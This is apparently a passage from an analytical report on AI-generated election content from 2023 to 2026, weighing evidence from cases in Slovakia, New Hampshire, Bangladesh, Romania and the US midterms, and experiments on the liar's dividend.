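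Some cases are also hard to classify as either "deceptive" or "not deceptive". Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026), in *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, combined data from two trackers of the 2024 elections and identified seven practices: informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming, impostering and spoofing. They used these to discuss whether the communicator is authentic and whether the content is correct, since one can be true without the other. For example, Imran Khan's AI speech from prison used a synthetic voice but carried his own party's message.

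*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, separates obvious from hidden uses of AI, and promotional from derogatory ones. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, to limit the legal and reputational risks. This helps explain why so many documented cases were not deceptive. Those risks give a consultant with a business to protect reasons to avoid hidden attacks, however good the software gets, but they matter much less to someone running an anonymous Facebook page.

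The study presents this as an alternative to explanations based on the quality, cost and distribution of fakes, including those of Simon and colleagues and of Kapoor and Narayanan. The explanations seem compatible, since a propagandist can find deepfakes both unnecessary and risky, but they lead to different expectations. If legal and reputational risks hold people back, hidden attacks should become more common wherever those risks decrease.

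### Elections in 2025 and 2026

Evidence for 2025 is thin. CIVICUS found no comprehensive data on deepfake disinformation in that year's elections and noted that news coverage had declined, which is the problem Paeth described. Diari Catalunya's *Malicious AI use in elections affects almost half of the world's countries* reports that an observatory at the University of Girona has found such use in almost half of the world's countries since 2023. Like IPIE's 80 percent, that figure measures how widespread the practice is, not its volume.

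Bangladesh voted again on 12 February 2026. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026) describes a review of fact-checks that identified 72 cases of misleading AI content between December 2025 and February 2026. Nearly half showed political figures doing or saying things they had not done or said. Another 28 percent were false quotes on "photocards", the news graphics that Bangladeshi outlets post on social media. These fakes often carried a trusted outlet's logo.

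The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, which won by a landslide, was the subject of 47 cases. Global Voices calls these an assault, but some of its examples look flattering, such as a fake photograph of the party's leader, Tarique Rahman, digging a field beside a constituent. Supporters may have made some of them.

The article calls the vote Bangladesh's first "AI-saturated" election. Seventy-two cases in about three months is far more than IPIE's 2024 average of four per country, but the two counts used different methods, and one country's fact-checkers will find cases that a global media survey misses. The review also covered only AI content, so it cannot show whether the ratio of 20 cheapfakes to one deepfake had changed. AI fakes probably became more common in Bangladesh, but the size of the increase is unknown.

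The increase is much clearer in the United States, where the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted AI-made ads before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified at least 164 by early September. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported that the project raised its count in October to 220 ads, with more than $137 million spent on them, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. The number of ads had grown by about a third and spending by about 70 percent, so average spending per ad had also risen.

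*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a later total and reported that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads. Spending is a better guide to exposure than a list of incidents, because campaigns pay to put ads in front of people. But spending on all political ads had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Known AI ads therefore made up less than 3 percent of that spending, even after growing more than 3,000-fold. The project called its October figure for AI ads "almost certainly" too low, since AI is hard to detect.

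It is harder to establish how many of these ads were meant to deceive. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Ridout and Franz (2026) blamed a patchwork of state laws in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, and there is no federal rule. But a missing label doesn't prove an intent to deceive. One ad showed a Republican candidate for governor of Florida hosting a party at which Iranian leaders attacked a Star of David with scimitars, which few viewers can have mistaken for real footage.

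Other ads came closer to deception. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that a conservative nonprofit attacked Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, with AI-generated ads that skewed his words and positions. A viewer could know that the pictures were synthetic and still be misled about what he had said. Counting only the videos that people mistook for real would miss this effect.

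AI-generated text is easier to hide. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the case. Some legitimate outlets did publish the stories. GMF's tracker would have excluded them because it did not cover text.

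No count from 2024 or 2026 measured realism in a way that allows a comparison. The tools have improved, but many of the American advertisers used them for caricature. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when the chatbots had made the material themselves. The tests don't show whether voters can identify such material, but they suggest that a tracker would be hard to automate.

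Detecting AI content would be less of a problem if its makers disclosed it. But the German Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Democracy Initiative*, which tried to count incidents in six countries, found that campaigns often have little incentive to reveal that they use AI. India's Election Commission has directed parties to keep records of all their synthetic content so that it can check them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic media in elections and politics in India*. Those records could eventually show how much AI content the parties make openly, but they won't cover content from anonymous pages.

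## Did AI-generated content change votes or damage trust in elections?

Nobody has shown that AI-generated content changed the result of a national election in 2023 or 2024, though it could have changed some votes. The evidence on trust comes mostly from experiments. These found that politicians can gain by calling real evidence fake, but found little sign that this makes people trust the media less.

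A defeat that follows a fake doesn't show that the fake caused it, because the candidate might have lost anyway. Measuring the effect would require estimating how the same people would have voted without seeing the fake. In Bangladesh, Nigar won after a fake video announcing her withdrawal, while Begum lost after a very similar one. Anyone who had heard only about Begum might have concluded that the deepfake worked. Nigar's victory also doesn't show that the fake had no effect, because she might have received more votes without it.

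### Slovakia's fake recording

People most often cite Slovakia as the country where a deepfake swung an election. Two days before the vote on 30 September 2023, an audio clip spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a well-known journalist. Both quickly denied that it was real, but the country was in its pre-election "silence period", when the media may not discuss the election. Robert Fico's party Smer, which had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, then came first.

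Much of the case that the deepfake decided the election depends on exit polls that had put Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, argue that Fico's support looked lower than it was because his distrustful supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters. In any case, exit polls question people who have just voted, so anyone the clip had won over would already have counted as a Fico voter. A gap between the exit polls and the result is a polling error and cannot measure the clip's effect.

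Polls from before the clip are a better comparison, and they had forecast a Smer victory, according to *Robert Fico's Direction-Social Democracy (Smer-SD) leads the general elections in Slovakia* (Deloy, 2023). Smer won by more than expected, with 22.94 percent to Progressive Slovakia's 17.96 percent. The clip may have added to that margin, or the polls may have underestimated Smer because Fico's supporters were reluctant to answer pollsters.

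Fico's party beat Šimečka's by about 148,000 votes. For the clip to have cost Šimečka first place, some 74,000 people would have had to switch from his party to Fico's, or about 148,000 of his supporters would have had to stay at home. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reported that tens of thousands of people heard the recording. If that was the whole audience, nearly all of them would have had to change their vote. The true audience was probably larger, because the clip first spread on the messaging app Telegram and also travelled by chain email. Prominent politicians shared it too, although Fico himself kept silent. Its spread on Telegram made its origin even harder to trace, according to the International Press Institute's *Deepfake audio of Denník N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse*.

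Even an effect too small to change which party finished first could have changed who governed. Fico formed a three-party coalition with Hlas and the nationalist SNS that held 79 of the 150 seats. SNS had cleared the 5 percent threshold for entering parliament by fewer than 20,000 votes, and the other two parties would have lacked a majority without it. There is no evidence, however, that the clip moved anyone to SNS.

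Fico's victory had other possible causes. OSW, a Polish research institute, attributed it to Smer rebuilding its support during three years in opposition and to the party's more radical rhetoric. De Nadal and Jančárik point to fatigue with the war in Ukraine and very low trust in institutions. Before the election, only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Many listeners therefore already believed the kind of claim the recording seemed to prove. That would have left fewer people for it to persuade, but it could have given Fico's supporters another reason to vote.

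Afifi makes that second argument in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, but calls the analysis speculative because data are lacking. Aspen Digital (2024), a programme that spent the year preparing officials and companies for AI in elections, states flatly that the candidate lost the election because of the fake, but offers no evidence. The clip probably changed some votes, but it is much less likely to have changed enough to decide who came first.

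### The Biden robocall

The origin of the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire is much better documented. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording, which imitated the president's voice and urged listeners to save their vote for November. Thousands of voters received it two days before the state's primary on 23 January 2024. Kramer testified that he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

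The call urged Democrats not to vote, but it did not change the winner. Biden won even though his name was not on the ballot and supporters had to write it in. The call may still have kept some people at home. Overall turnout can't show how many, because Biden had not campaigned in the state after a dispute over the primary's date, so earlier primaries are a poor comparison. Comparing turnout among people who received the call with turnout among similar people who did not would be more informative. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders judged in *AI and the 2024 Elections* (Schneier on Security, 2024) that the call did not appear to have made much difference.

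The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He told the Associated Press that he would not pay. Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges. His lawyers had argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a straw poll, and that he had not impersonated a candidate because Biden was not a declared candidate. These arguments did not concern the call's effect on voters, so the acquittal is not evidence that the call was harmless.

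### Romania's annulled vote

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's presidential election on 6 December 2024, after the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu won the first round. The ruling referred to undeclared campaign funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, but the court did not identify a deepfake or any other AI-generated content that had misled voters.

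Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat*, written shortly before the annulment, describes an investigation into whether fake accounts and poor enforcement of TikTok's rules had helped Georgescu. Someone may have used AI to run such accounts or write their comments, but fake accounts can promote ordinary videos just as well, and the allegations were mainly about coordinated promotion and hidden money. The Romanian case shows that online manipulation can lead a court to cancel an election, but it is weak evidence about deepfakes.

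### What observers concluded

Meta and the Abundance Institute, an American technology policy group, gave the most reassuring verdicts. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said any impact on Meta's services was "modest and limited in scope". He was describing how much AI content Meta had found, not how voters responded to it. The Abundance Institute found no evidence that generative AI had harmed the process or outcome of the US election. Its tracker collected news articles, so it would have missed any effect that journalists had not noticed.

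The team at New York University told Linzer and colleagues that the effect on the US election was unknown, though they thought people had overstated the risks. These views are compatible, since a forecast can be unjustified even if nobody has measured what happened. Zeve Sanderson, a member of the team, told NPR that there was still no rigorous picture of who had used generative AI at scale, or why. Hany Farid was more willing to guess, and thought AI fakes had not changed the outcome of the election but had affected people's thinking.

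Adrienne Goldstein of the German Marshall Fund saw a clear impact in specific cases outside the United States. Linzer and colleagues report her view without naming the cases, so it is unclear whether she meant lost votes, harm to a candidate or heavy press coverage. A deepfake can seriously affect the person it depicts without changing an election.

Schneier and Sanders wrote in December 2024 that AI-made misinformation was "not as catastrophic as feared" and that it was unclear whether any of the fakes had a real effect. They were more willing to say that AI helped candidates who used it openly, such as Jason Palmer, a little-known candidate who they wrote beat Biden in American Samoa's Democratic contest at least partly because of AI-generated emails, texts, audio and video. Fewer than 100 people voted, so the campaign needed to persuade very few, but Schneier and Sanders don't show that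 these messages worked better than ordinary ones would have.

*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) found no documented case in which a deepfake video had decisively altered a 2024 election. Raza limits the claim to video because researchers had prepared for video. Of 389 papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake, 71 percent dealt with videos of public figures. She treats the Slovak recording as the closest counterexample and writes that the AI fakes that have plausibly affected outcomes have been audio.

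Her distinction is useful, since the Slovak clip and the Biden call were both audio. But "no documented case" offers little reassurance, because investigators almost never establish that a single deepfake, newspaper story or debate changed an election's result. Linzer and colleagues similarly warn that people set the standard for an AI effect so high that only a dramatic upheaval could have met it.

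### Why the effect was probably small

Research on campaigning in general gives the best reason to expect a small effect. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments that found campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. If professional campaigns with billions of dollars struggle to change votes, most fakes probably do too. Still, a shocking recording might affect people more than another advert, and the zero estimate does not cover primaries such as New Hampshire's.

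Aspen Digital and others argue that demand drives misinformation, meaning people seek out claims that fit what they already believe. Dilip, a trader in Jaipur, told NPR that he enjoyed AI memes mocking the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi but had already decided how to vote. This argument explains well why few people switch sides, but it doesn't rule out an effect on turnout, because material that flatters supporters could still motivate them to vote. De Nadal and Jančárik add that studies showing low consumption of misinformation come from a limited range of countries, and that people probably consume more in countries like Slovakia, where trust in the news is low.

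Others point out that cheapfakes served just as well, and fact-checkers did find several times as many cheapfakes as AI fakes. This explains why AI added little to the existing supply of false content, but it doesn't show that false content as a whole had little effect.

There is less evidence that fear of new laws held campaigns back. Sahid SK, an Indian artist who makes AI content, said there were few deepfakes because "everybody's afraid of legal notices", but he meant defamation suits from angry candidates, which are an old risk. *Why didn't AI 'happen' in 2024's elections?*, by Who Targets Me, puts more weight on reputation, arguing that most campaigns won't rely on tools they can't control. Both explanations fit the finding in *Generative Propaganda* that creators avoided hidden attacks to limit their risks. But these fears could fade. Kramer's acquittal and unpaid fine are a weak deterrent,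 and American campaigns spent heavily on AI ads in 2026.

Who Targets Me also argues that fakes mostly stayed on the platform where they first appeared. It gives no figures, and the best-known cases don't fit that pattern. The Suharto video spread to several platforms, and the Slovak clip reached social networks and email inboxes. Obscure fakes may well have stayed on one platform, but that could be because few people wanted to share them.

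Another of its explanations, that AI tools "aren't very good yet", is now out of date. If poor quality limited the effect in 2024, that year's results are of little use for predicting elections held with better tools. The limits on persuasion and on people's attention should last longer than the limits on quality.

### Did preparation help?

Aspen Digital argues, in reply to the sceptics, that early action by companies, officials and civil society reduced the harm. Meta said its systems had rejected 590,000 requests to create images of leading American politicians in the month before the US election. Some of those requests were presumably for jokes, and users whom Meta refused could try another tool. Schneier and Sanders said that OpenAI's enforcement of its ban on political uses was ineffective and that such use was widespread.

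If preparation was the main reason for the quiet year, fakes should have done more damage where companies and officials had prepared less. Nobody has made that comparison properly, and it would be difficult because the least prepared countries tend to have the fewest people looking for fakes. Preparation may have prevented some harm, but if the sceptics are right, the effect would have been small even without it.

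Luck may have helped too. Linzer and colleagues point out that Donald Trump's quick victory spared the United States a long, contested count. The 2024 election therefore did not test how a fake video of officials destroying ballots would affect trust in the days after a close vote. Such a video could give people a reason to reject the result even if it changed no votes.

### Trust and the liar's dividend

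In the US campaign, a candidate for governor of North Carolina strongly implied that AI had produced the reports of his racist and inappropriate online activity. He lost, but he might have lost by more without the excuse. Experiments can better test whether such excuses work, because researchers can show everyone the same scandal and vary only the politician's reply.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving one of four former politicians. Some then saw an invented reply in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation, either by saying that nobody could know what was true any more or by blaming political opponents.

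Politicians kept more support when they falsely called written reports of a scandal misinformation. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of people who read about a scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a false claim of misinformation. These claims mostly failed against video. Only one of four video tests found a gain, in November 2022, for politicians who blamed their opponents.

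Even the result for written reports may have little to do with AI. Calling a report misinformation was more effective than apologising, but not significantly more effective than simply denying it. Politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes existed, so the experiments don't show that AI has made lying more rewarding. The experiments also ended in the month ChatGPT came out, before most people had used generative AI.

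Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that politicians can benefit when a real video is falsely called a deepfake. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants who then read that the clip was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 among those who read an apology.

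People may have become more willing to doubt video since the American experiments, but the two studies used different comparisons. An apology confirms the scandal, so some of the difference may reflect the harm from admitting fault rather than the benefit of lying. Belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference.

Neither study found that a false claim of fakery directly reduced trust in the media, with one exception. Schiff and colleagues found lower trust after such a claim than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the journalists were right. In the German study, people who thought the clip was fake also tended to trust the media less, but their distrust may have come first. An experiment that tests a single false claim also cannot show how years of such claims would affect trust.

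The broader complaint that AI made public debate noisier is harder to test. Farid described a "general polluting of the information ecosystem" in which people started to give up, and Michael Zelenko of Rest of World gave a similar description. Linzer and colleagues think voters could plausibly struggle to find accurate information among so much poor material, but they acknowledge that the harm is difficult to measure. Trust can also be low for other reasons, as it already was in Slovakia before the fake recording appeared.

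### Persuasion by chatbot

Campaigns can also try to win voters over without faking anything, by using a chatbot to answer their individual questions. Takahiro Anno, an obscure independent candidate for governor of Tokyo, used an AI avatar to respond to 8,600 questions from voters and came fifth out of 56 candidates. Schneier and Sanders call this perhaps the most effective use of AI to connect with voters. But Anno's result doesn't prove that the avatar won him votes, just as Šimečka's defeat doesn't prove that the fake recording lost him any.

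Even if the avatar did help him, the case would neither confirm nor refute the predictions for 2024, which were mainly about deepfakes and mass-produced lies, not candidates who openly used AI to answer voters.
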